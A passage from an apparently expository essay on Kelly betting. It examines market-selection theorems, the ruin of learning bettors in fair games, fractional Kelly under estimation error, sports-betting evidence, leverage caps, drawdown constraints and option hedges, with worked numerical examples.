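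If the newcomer can choose how much to save, he does much better. With a discount factor of 0.75, he would save 94% of his wealth each period, compared with the log trader's 75%. He would still overbet, but his log share would grow by about 0.21 per period while his share remained small. This is why the later theorems, which let traders choose their saving, don't need log utility.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, and the other always expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and his share of their joint wealth grows. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has only 1.7% of the total after ten periods. In a complete market, the accurate trader could have bet against the asset tripling.

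Log utility helps here because a log trader's saving doesn't depend on the return he expects. If both traders had log utility, they would save the same share and stay equally rich. Blume and Easley report Sandroni's more general point that traders with log utility and correct beliefs still have an advantage in incomplete markets.

Even a log trader with correct beliefs can vanish if the economy keeps growing. For a trader with utility c^a/a, where c is consumption, Blume and Easley add a times the economy's growth rate to the survival index. This adds nothing for a log trader, for whom a is zero. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a period, and an equally patient trader with square-root utility believes that A has a probability of 0.7. His error lowers his index by 0.023 and growth raises it by 0.025, so the log trader vanishes. The square-root trader is more willing to put off consumption,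 which earns a high return in a growing economy. The log trader's consumption still grows by 4.8% a period, even though his share of total consumption tends to zero.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues find more generally that the market eliminates inaccurate traders if either total endowments or relative risk aversion is bounded. The second condition presumably applies to traders with the same preferences, since both traders in the last example have constant relative risk aversion. Kogan and colleagues also show that a trader's long-run effect on prices depends on how much his share of consumption fluctuates, which is a separate matter from whether he survives.

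DeLong and three co-authors argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could survive as a group. Each trader's share of wealth would tend to zero, but a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with an unlimited number of traders. Suppose, for example, that a bettor stakes half his wealth on each of 100 tosses of the 60% coin. About half of his expected wealth comes from runs with at least 82 heads, which happen about once in 500,000 attempts. Among a thousand such bettors, each with his own coin, almost certainly none will be that lucky, and as the tosses continue, the wealth of all of them will tend to zero.

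### Competition between fixed rules

Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, in *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, leave out utility and beliefs and let investment rules compete directly. Each investor in their market keeps a fixed share of his investments in each asset. Their version of the Kelly rule matches these shares to expected dividends. If one company pays 60% of all dividends on average and another pays 40%, the Kelly investor puts 60% of his money in the first and 40% in the second, whatever the prices.

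The survival theorems prove that investors who use the Kelly rule end up with all the wealth, however little they start with, if everyone else uses a different fixed rule. The proof shows that the log of the Kelly investors' share of wealth rises on average as long as the market as a whole is invested in different proportions from theirs. Their share can't exceed 100%, so it must level off, and it can do so only once the other investors have almost nothing.

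This is a strong result about investors' shares of total wealth shrinking toward zero, but bankruptcy is impossible in the model. Nobody can borrow or sell short, and everyone reinvests the same fraction of their wealth and holds some of every asset. An investor's share therefore cannot fall by more than a certain factor in one period, so it never reaches zero.

Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets*, reach a similar conclusion for assets that last one period. Once investors who follow expected payoffs own nearly everything, no newcomer with a different rule can keep a lasting share of the wealth, and no other rule has this property. Unlike the theorems about survival indices, this result allows incomplete markets, but it too assumes that nobody can borrow.

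A plug-in bettor doesn't keep fixed proportions, because his stake depends on past prices. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, allow for this and find that there may be no overall winner. Which of two rules makes wealth grow faster can depend on the current price, and that price depends on who owns most of the wealth.

Reacting to past prices can also make the market unstable. Suppose one trader owns nearly everything and raises the share he puts in an asset by 1.5 points for each point higher its last price was. If the price is one point higher today, his buying makes the next price 1.5 points higher and the one after that 2.25 points higher. This is a simple form of the feedback between prices and stakes seen in the simulated markets. Bottazzi and Dindo still require every trader to put a positive amount in each asset, because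 a trader who didn't would almost surely reach zero or negative wealth at some finite date.

### Learning in a game with no edge

Most of these theorems assume that there is an edge to learn. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, prove that in a fair game, many well-known methods of learning the stake lose everything in the long run with probability one. These include Cover's method and a plug-in version of Kelly betting, which stakes the fraction that would have made wealth grow fastest so far. They use "bankruptcy" for what we have called asymptotic ruin.

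They also give an exact test. Suppose the bettor stakes f₁ on the first bet, f₂ on the second and so on, without ever losing everything on a single bet. In a fair game, his wealth tends to zero if

f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + …

is infinite, and settles at a positive amount if the sum is finite. The reason is the drag from volatility. In a fair game, a stake of f gains nothing on average but lowers expected log wealth by about f²/2 on an even-money bet. The total drag therefore grows in proportion to the sum of the squared stakes.

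A learner's stakes shrink as he discovers that the game is fair, but not fast enough to keep the sum of their squares finite. After n tosses, his estimate of the edge has a typical error of about 1/√n, so his squared stake is about 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The hardest part of the proof is to show that unusual sequences of results can't keep the sum of his squared stakes finite.

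The loss is very slow. A Bayesian with α = β = 1 who bets on a fair coin has a median wealth of about 0.15 after 100 tosses, 0.016 after 10,000 and 0.0016 after a million. His expected wealth stays at 1 because every bet is fair, so some bettors do well for a while. But his chance of ever reaching ten times his starting wealth is at most 10%.

On the 60% coin, the same bettor's stake settles near 20% and his wealth grows exponentially. The squared stakes add up to infinity here too, but the test applies only to fair games. With an edge, the expected gain on each bet exceeds the drag.

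A bettor can avoid losing everything in a fair game by making his stakes shrink faster, but he will gain little from a favourable game. If he stakes 1/2 of his wealth on the first toss, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the squares of these fractions have a finite sum. But on the 60% coin, his wealth typically grows only about tenfold in a million tosses.

Setting aside some cash works better. Wang and colleagues show that if a bettor divides his money among fixed stakes, his wealth in a fair game settles at the share he gave to a stake of zero. If he keeps half his money in cash and uses Cover's method with the rest, he ends a fair game with half his starting wealth. With an edge, he ends with about half of what he would have had by using Cover's method with all his money, but his long-run growth rate is the same.

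None of these bettors can fall into debt, because Wang and colleagues limit each bet to what the bettor can afford to lose, but a bettor can still go bankrupt by staking everything. A plug-in bettor who sees heads on the first toss finds that staking 100% on heads would have grown his wealth fastest, so he stakes everything on heads until the first tail bankrupts him, even with a 60% coin. Wang and colleagues list his rule among those that make wealth grow exponentially when there is an edge, but for a coin this is true only if he caps his stake below 100%.

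### Whether selection protects Kelly bettors

The argument that Kelly bettors don't go bankrupt because markets select them has problems at every step.

Markets select Kelly bettors under some conditions, such as equal saving rates and correct beliefs. But a log trader with correct beliefs can vanish in a growing economy, or if other traders are more patient. Selection also works only on the traders who are present, so if all of them overbet, the winner may just be the one who overbets least. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is slow.

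The argument also uses "Kelly bettor" in two senses. In the theorems cited in his favour, he either knows the true probabilities or learns them in the long run. A plug-in bettor who uses only the last two years of prices never learns them, because he discards old data as fast as he collects new data. His average error doesn't tend to zero, so the theorem cited to show that he survives implies that he vanishes in a complete market with bounded consumption if he competes with an equally patient trader who knows the true probabilities.

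A trader who survives forever can't have gone bankrupt, since he would have had nothing left to recover with, but he may have come very close. Suppose two log traders bet against each other on a fair coin, and one believes the chance of heads is 0.6 while the other believes it is 0.4. They are equally wrong, so they have the same survival index and both survive. Each head multiplies the ratio of their wealths by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 32, which makes one trader more than 300,000 times as rich as the other. Blume and Easley show that in cases like this each trader's share of the wealth comes arbitrarily close to both zero and 100% again and again.

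Finally, the models exclude the kind of bankruptcy that threatens a leveraged bettor, most of them by banning borrowing or capping the stake. Blume and Easley instead assume that every trader gives a positive probability to everything that can happen. A trader who violates this, they write, "would not survive, so there is no cost to discarding them now". That is reasonable for studying who owns the wealth in the end, but it excludes the plug-in bettor who gives a crash zero probability because the record contains none.

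Market selection may even work through bankruptcies, as when a crash wipes out a bettor who has borrowed too much and his money passes to more careful investors.

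## Sizing rules that allow for estimation error

A bettor can build a margin for error into his stake, most simply by multiplying the plug-in stake by a fraction k below 1. If sampling error in the drift is the only problem, an exact formula gives the best k.

### How far to cut a plug-in stake

Suppose the bettor knows the volatility σ and estimates the drift μ from T years of prices. His plug-in stake is right on average and has a variance of 1/(σ²T). Let S be μ/σ, the excess drift per unit of volatility, which investors call the Sharpe ratio. The average of the plug-in stake times μ is S², and the average of its square times σ² is S² + 1/T. If he stakes k times the plug-in amount, his average growth above interest is therefore

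kS² − k²(S² + 1/T)/2.

This is highest at

k = S²T/(1 + S²T).

For the asset with μ = 5% and σ = 16%, S is 0.3125, and ten years of data give a best k of 0.49. This is about half Kelly because S²T is the squared ratio of the drift to its standard error, and the two are nearly equal here. At the best k, average growth is k times what a bettor who knew the drift would earn.

| Years of data | Best k | Growth at the best k | Growth at half the plug-in stake | Growth at the full plug-in stake |
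|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.6% | 1.2% | −5.1% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.4% | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.83 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 4.4% |

With ten years of data, halving the stake also lowers the chance of staking over twice the true Kelly fraction from 16% to 0.15%. It helps the 16% of bettors who estimate a negative drift less, because they still bet against a good asset, though they lose money more slowly.

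S depends on the drift, which the bettor doesn't know. If he knew S and σ, he could stake S/σ without estimating the drift. If he uses an estimate of S that is too high, k is also too high, so it reduces an oversized stake by too little. Suppose his ten-year average is 10% when the true drift is 5%. He calculates k = 0.80 and stakes 3.1 times his wealth, when the right stake is 1.95 times.

So the bettor needs an idea of S from somewhere else, such as the long-run returns of similar assets, which amounts to a prior. A Bayesian bettor whose prior for the drift is centred on zero with variance c stakes cT/(σ² + cT) times the plug-in amount, which is the formula for k with √c in place of μ. He should reduce the stake for estimation error only once. If pulling his estimate towards zero has already roughly halved the stake, halving it again for safety leaves about a quarter of the plug-in stake.

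Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, bases the reduction from full Kelly on how hard a trader has searched for a strategy. If the search has used up a share ϰ of the information in the data, the trader should stake at most 1/(1 + ϰ) of the Kelly amount. By this rule, a trader who has tried as many strategies as the data can support (ϰ = 1) should stake at most half Kelly.

### Evidence from sports betting

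*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) studies the same cut for a bet that either wins or loses. It multiplies the Kelly stake by k and chooses the k that gives the highest expected log growth over all the estimates a bettor might have made. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* reproduces one of its examples, an even-money bet with a true winning chance of 0.7. The best k is about one half if the estimated chance has a standard error of 0.2, and close to 1 if it is 0.05.

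The argument for the risky asset gives nearly the same answers. For an even-money bet with winning chance p and standard error s, it gives

k ≈ (2p − 1)²/((2p − 1)² + 4s²),

which is 0.50 and 0.94 in the two cases. An error of 0.2 is very large, about what a bettor would get from a record of only five bets. But most edges in sport are much smaller than this one. If the true chance is 0.55, a standard error of 0.05 already makes half Kelly the best choice, and it takes about 100 past bets to get the error down to that.

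Baker and McHale prove that some reduction in the Kelly stake is always best, provided the bettor can take either side of the bet. Their tests in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, one on simulated bets and one on tennis betting data, both favour the reduced stakes over ordinary Kelly. For our asset, a reduction also helps when the bettor can't take both sides. With ten years of data, a bettor who holds cash whenever his estimate is negative does best with k = 0.56, which gives average growth of 3.0%.

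*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a bettor who picks the right side but still needs to bet less than his calculated Kelly stake. A coin lands tails with probability 0.40. The bookmaker estimates the probability at 0.35 and pays 2.71 per unit on a winning tails bet, including the stake. The bettor estimates it at 0.45, so he calculates a Kelly stake of 12.9% of his wealth, when the correct one is 5.0%. At 12.9%, his wealth shrinks by 0.3% per bet. At half that stake, it grows by 0.19%, close to the best possible 0.21%.

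Uhrín and colleagues tested betting strategies on horse racing, basketball and soccer. They conclude that bettors need extra risk controls in practice and that an adaptive version of fractional Kelly suits a wide range of settings. According to *KellyBench* (2026), Bill Benter, a professional who bet on horse races on a large scale, had earlier used fractional Kelly to make his stakes less sensitive to estimation error.

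Some evidence goes against cutting every bet by the same fraction. In a preprint, Metel tested several rules on races at Tokyo Racecourse, starting with a wealth of 500 and averaging the results over five sets of 1,200 races. Full Kelly ended with 1,038 and half Kelly with 743. The best results, between 1,087 and 1,244, came from a "robust" rule that favours bets that remain valuable under most plausible errors in the probabilities. It bet on about half as many races as full Kelly, with larger stakes on each, and wagered about 15% less in total.

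Five sets of races are a small sample, and average final wealth favours bold rules because lucky runs raise it so much. Metel also appears to have fitted the model to the same races it then bet on, which would hide much of the estimation error. But dropping doubtful bets instead of shrinking every bet equally seems sound.

### Does uncertainty itself call for a smaller bet?

The online essay *Never Go Full Kelly* uses Baker and McHale's result to argue that people who are unsure of the odds should bet less than Kelly. A commenter objected that a bettor with log utility should stake the Kelly amount for his best estimate of the probability, however unsure he is. The Bayesian coin bettor follows this rule, since he needs only the mean of his belief. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides average over different things.

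Let p̂ be the bettor's estimate, f(p̂) the Kelly stake for that estimate, and b the payout per unit staked. The essay's author fixes the true chance p and averages

p log(1 + bkf(p̂)) + (1 − p) log(1 − kf(p̂))

over the estimates the bettor might have made. Large overestimates do a lot of damage, so the best k is below 1. The commenter replaces p with p̂ outside the logarithms, because p̂ is the bettor's own probability of winning once he has made the estimate. Then the best k is exactly 1.

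We can see what each side assumes by giving the bettor many different bets. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates the growth rate for an even-money bet with a winning chance of 0.5 + δ as 2aδ − a²/2, where a is a small stake. Suppose the true chances are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the bettor's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. Among bets that he puts at 60%, the true chance averages 55%, because many of the high estimates are too high.

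When a plug-in bettor estimates his chance of winning at 60%, he stakes 20%, which is twice the correct stake and gives him almost no growth. The same happens at every other estimate, so he gains almost nothing overall. Half Kelly earns 0.5% per bet at the 60% estimate. A Bayesian who knows how the true chances are spread corrects that estimate to 55% and stakes 10%, which is full Kelly for the corrected estimate and the same stake as half Kelly for the original one.

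Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Fraction*, derive the Bayesian rule by minimising the expected loss of log growth. In one example, a gambler has won 100 of 180 bets that return 1.909 per unit staked, and has a prior equivalent to 50 wins and 50 losses. Based on his record alone, his estimated chance of winning is 55.6% and his Kelly stake is 6.7% of his bankroll. With the prior included, the mean of his updated belief is 53.6%, which gives a stake of 2.5%. The whole reduction comes from the prior, and he has no reason to cut the stake again.

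Chu and colleagues note that the stake depends heavily on which loss the bettor minimises. If he minimises the expected squared error in the stake instead, this example gives about 3.9%. Under that measure the correct stake is zero for every unfavourable bet, however unfavourable, so it understates the harm of betting on the worst ones.

A prior can also raise the stake. The Bayesian investor whose asset returned nothing for ten years still held leverage of 1.0, while the plug-in investor held only cash. Uncertainty gives the prior more weight, which lowers the bet only if the prior is less favourable than the data.

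The essay's author replied that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Someone who says 50% about every match may be right half the time, but should be wary of accepting bets from people who follow the sport. The commenter answered that this danger comes from the other side knowing more. The offer of a bet is then evidence, and the bettor should include it in his estimate.

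The essay's example of the 2020 US presidential election shows how much this can matter. Betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance of winning, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. A Kelly bettor who trusted the forecast completely would have staked 75% of his wealth. Giving the market equal weight would have lowered his estimate to 75% and his stake to 37.5%, which is full Kelly for the new estimate but half Kelly for the original 90%.

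The commenter has the better argument about a bettor with log utility and a prior he trusts. But few people have such a prior, and the essay's author says the advice is mainly for those with only a vague sense of their uncertainty. For them, reducing a raw estimate is a reasonable substitute for Bayes' rule.

### Other reasons to bet a fraction

*Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) uses simulation to compare several explanations for betting less than the full Kelly stake. It starts with an even-money bet that has a 70% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 40%. When the chance varies randomly around 70% from bet to bet, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the simulated best stake is 38%. In theory it stays at 40%, because only the average chance matters, so the small difference is probably simulation noise.

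Dislike of bad outcomes reduces the stake more. If the bettor wants the best result in the worst tenth of cases, instead of the best median, the stake falls from 40% to 28%. This reason for betting less applies even if he knows the odds exactly, since half Kelly makes deep falls much rarer.

Doubts about the model can matter just as much. In another example from the same essay, a share has a 60% chance of rising 25% and a 40% chance of falling 25%, so the Kelly stake is 80%. Adding a 1% chance that the share becomes worthless lowers the best stake to about 46% in simulation (the exact figure is 49%). A bettor who suspects that his model omits a similar risk, but can't identify it, may cut his stake instead.

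Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, draw the opposite lesson from a similar comparison. They find many cases where the Kelly stake for the true distribution is far smaller than the stake calculated from a sample, and some where it is zero. They see these cases as golden opportunities that the theory rejects. But a sample can make a bet look better than it is by missing a rare, large loss, as it did for the investor whose record contained no crash.

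### A horizon effect that log bettors can ignore

Markov (2025), in *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, derives half Kelly for an investor who dislikes variable results and so maximises the mean of log wealth minus λ/2 times its variance. If the investor knows the drift, the best leverage is the Kelly fraction divided by 1 + λ, so λ = 1 gives half Kelly. *Optimal Betting* (2025) also obtains fractional Kelly from a penalty on variability.

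Markov then makes the drift uncertain and concludes that an investor with a longer horizon should use less leverage. He thinks this challenges the theorems in favour of Kelly betting, because they often assume an endless horizon. His formula for the best leverage is

μ̂/((1 + λ)(σ² + Vτ)),

where μ̂ is the mean of the investor's belief about the excess drift, V is its variance and τ is the horizon in years. As written, it makes leverage depend on the horizon even when λ is zero, which is the case of log utility.

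That doesn't follow from the distribution of log wealth that Markov himself derives, where uncertainty about the drift appears in the variance but not in the mean. With the investor's leverage f included, the result is the formula found earlier for a bettor with utility wealth^a/a, with a = −λ:

f = μ̂/((1 + λ)σ² + λVτ).

When λ is zero, the sizing rule does not depend on the horizon. Volatility lowers average log growth because gains and losses compound, but uncertainty about a constant drift does not. The unknown drift is as likely to raise log wealth above its expected value as to lower it by the same amount.

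Suppose the belief's mean and standard deviation are both 5%, the volatility is 16% and the horizon is 30 years. For a log investor, Markov's formula gives leverage of 0.50, and the corrected one gives 1.95. With λ = 1, however, leverage falls as the horizon lengthens, as it did for the cautious bettor with utility −1/wealth. So a long horizon is a good reason to cut the stake only for people more cautious than a log bettor.

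### Half of 20 is still 10

All these cuts multiply the estimated stake by a fraction, so they help little if the estimate is very wrong. After two good years, with returns of 20% and a measured volatility of 10%, the plug-in bettor calculated a stake of 20. The correct stake once volatility returned to 20% was 1.25.

| Rule after the two good years | Leverage | Sudden fall that takes everything |
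|---|---|---|
| Full plug-in stake | 20 | 5% |
| Formula for the best k, using the estimated S | 17.8 | 5.6% |
| Half Kelly | 10 | 10% |
| Quarter Kelly | 5 | 20% |
| Half Kelly with a leverage cap of 2 | 2 | 50% |

The formula for k barely helps, because the same two years that inflated the stake also make it look reliable. Those years give an estimated S of 2, and so a k of 0.89. Half Kelly leaves leverage of 10, at which a 10% fall bankrupts the bettor. To reduce leverage to 1.25, he would need to stake one sixteenth of the Kelly amount, a fraction nobody chooses in advance.

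Fractional Kelly therefore protects against ordinary overbetting, where the estimate may be two or three times too high. The bettor needs either a volatility estimate that allows for rougher markets or a limit that does not depend on the estimate to protect against an overshoot after a calm run.

### Leverage caps and stress-loss limits

A leverage cap is a fixed ceiling on the position, whatever the formula gives. One way to choose it is to ask how far the price could fall before the bettor can sell, and how much of his wealth he could bear to lose. If the fall is D and the bearable loss is L, leverage must be at most

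L/D.

If an investor is willing to lose at most half his wealth in a 25% fall, the cap is 2. If he expects to sell 7% below the price just after the fall, the total fall is about 30% and the cap is 1.65. Setting L to 100% gives a cap of 1/D, which only just avoids bankruptcy.

A cap also helps against ordinary overbetting. The example is again our usual asset, with ten years of data and a bettor who holds cash when his estimate is negative.

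| Cap on the plug-in stake | Average growth above interest |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 2.9% |

Half Kelly without a cap earns 2.9%. A cap of 2 does better because it leaves small stakes alone and limits the largest ones, which cause most of the loss. It looks especially good here because it is close to the true Kelly fraction of 1.95, but every cap in the table does better than no cap.

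A bettor who ignored the record and always held leverage of 1 would earn 3.7%, more than with any of these rules, but he would need some other reason to believe the drift was positive. In the bubbles that Gerlach and colleagues simulated, a cap also made bankruptcies rarer, even for bettors who knew the drift.

The cap fails if the bettor calculates D from recent prices. Suppose he wants to lose no more than 20% of his wealth on the worst day in a hundred, and assumes that returns are normally distributed. At 20% volatility, he can use leverage of 6.8. When he measures 10% after the calm run, the same limit allows 13.7. This limit rises along with the stake it should restrain, and it does not bound the loss on the very worst days.

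The leverage limit also depends on the time needed to sell. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) studies returns with fatter tails than the normal distribution, measured by an index α that equals 2 in the normal case. The limit is proportional to τ^(−1/α), where τ is the holding time. Lengthening the holding time from one day to 20 therefore divides the limit by 4.5 if returns are normal, and by 5.8 if α is 1.7.

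A fixed stress fall, such as the 22.6% drop of October 1987 or something worse, doesn't shrink in calm markets. Neither an excellent record nor low volatility can lead a bettor who sizes his position by it to take a larger one. He still has to choose the stress fall, though, and a larger fall can bankrupt him if his leverage is above 1.

### A limit on the chance of a large loss

Busseti and colleagues maximise growth subject to a limit on risk. The bettor chooses a level of wealth α, as a share of his starting wealth, and a probability β. The chance of his wealth ever falling below α must be less than β. They call such a fall a drawdown, but measure it from starting wealth, not from the latest peak.

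That condition is hard to use directly, so they replace it with a stricter one. Let W be the factor by which one round of betting multiplies wealth, and let λ = log β/log α. The bettor maximises the expected log of W subject to

E[W^(−λ)] ≤ 1.

This works because the condition stops the expected value of wealth raised to the power −λ from rising above its starting value of 1. If wealth falls below α, this quantity exceeds α^(−λ). The chance of that must be less than α^λ, which equals β, or the expected value would be above 1. The problem is also convex, so standard software can reliably find the best portfolio even with many bets.

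Suppose the bettor accepts a 10% chance of ever falling below 70% of his starting wealth. Then λ is 6.46, and his chance of ever falling below half of his starting wealth is at most 1.1%. On the 60% coin, his stake drops from 20% to 5.4% and his growth from 0.020 to 0.0094 per toss. In the continuous model, the condition limits him to 2/(1 + λ) of the Kelly fraction, which is about 27% here.

With many bets, the rule can also change which ones the bettor holds. Busseti and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 19 risky bets and cash. The Kelly portfolio grew by 0.062 per round and had a 40% chance of falling below 70% of its starting value. The constrained portfolio grew by 0.043 and had a 7.3% chance. When they loosened the constraint until that chance was about 10%, growth was 0.047, compared with about 0.035 for fractional Kelly at the same risk. In a second experiment, with returns more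 like those of shares, fractional Kelly did about as well as their method.

Their guarantee assumes that the bettor knows the odds. If the true drift of an asset is half his estimate, the 10% chance of falling below 70% becomes 38%. For the bettor with an estimated stake of 20, the rule still allows leverage of 5.4. If volatility returns to 20%, that is more than four times the correct stake, so he is certain to fall below 70% eventually. A sudden fall of 19% in the asset would also bankrupt him.

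The method can guard against jumps, but only those the bettor includes in the distribution. In the earlier example with a 25% crash every ten years on average, the log bettor's stake was 1.76. The same 10% limit lowers it to 0.51, and a crash then costs him 13% of his wealth instead of 44%.

### Adding a put option

Lillo and colleagues try to remove estimation risk with put options, in a market with only two outcomes per round. In one example, the bettor believes a share priced at 100 will either double or halve, with equal probability, while bonds pay 5%. He can also trade a put that lets its owner sell the share for 110 at the end of the round. If his beliefs are right, the put is worth 36.2.

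The ordinary Kelly portfolio holds 40% of the investor's wealth in the share and the rest in bonds. He can get the same results by holding 67% in shares, 24% in puts and 9% in bonds, or by selling puts worth 30% of his wealth and holding 7% in shares and 123% in bonds. All three portfolios turn 1 into 1.43 if the share doubles and 0.83 if it halves, so options add nothing when the estimates are correct.

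The results differ when the estimated size of the moves is wrong. The next table shows what their formulas give in three cases. In each case, the price is multiplied or divided by the factor shown, and the put costs 36.2% of the share price.

| True factor | Growth per round, no options | Buying puts | Selling puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9% | −4.8% | 15.7% |
| 2 (as he believes) | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
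| 3 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 1.0% |

The bettor doesn't know which way he is wrong, so Lillo and colleagues divide his money between the last two portfolios. With an equal split, he always has at least half of what the better portfolio alone would have given him. In the long run, nearly all his money is in the better portfolio and his growth rate approaches the higher of the two, by the same reasoning as for Cover's universal portfolio. In their simulations, the mixture matched the better portfolio after 300 rounds, but not after five.

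They conclude that this fully eliminates estimation risk in the long run. This is correct in their model, but only because the option market makes the same mistake as the bettor. If the true factor is 3, a correctly priced put would cost about 53, and he buys it for 36. If the factor is 1.5, it would cost about 22, and he sells it for 36. The extra growth comes from these wrong prices and would disappear if other traders knew the true size of the moves. He must also be able to sell options and trade new ones every round, and the model has no trading costs.

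Buying puts protects against a jump. The second portfolio holds as many puts as shares, so it keeps 83% of his wealth however far the price falls in one round. It loses 4.8% per round when the moves are smaller than the option price implies. But the mixture puts half his money in the portfolio that sells the same puts, so if the share became worthless in the first round, the mixture would lose 40% of his wealth, slightly more than the 37% he would lose with no options.
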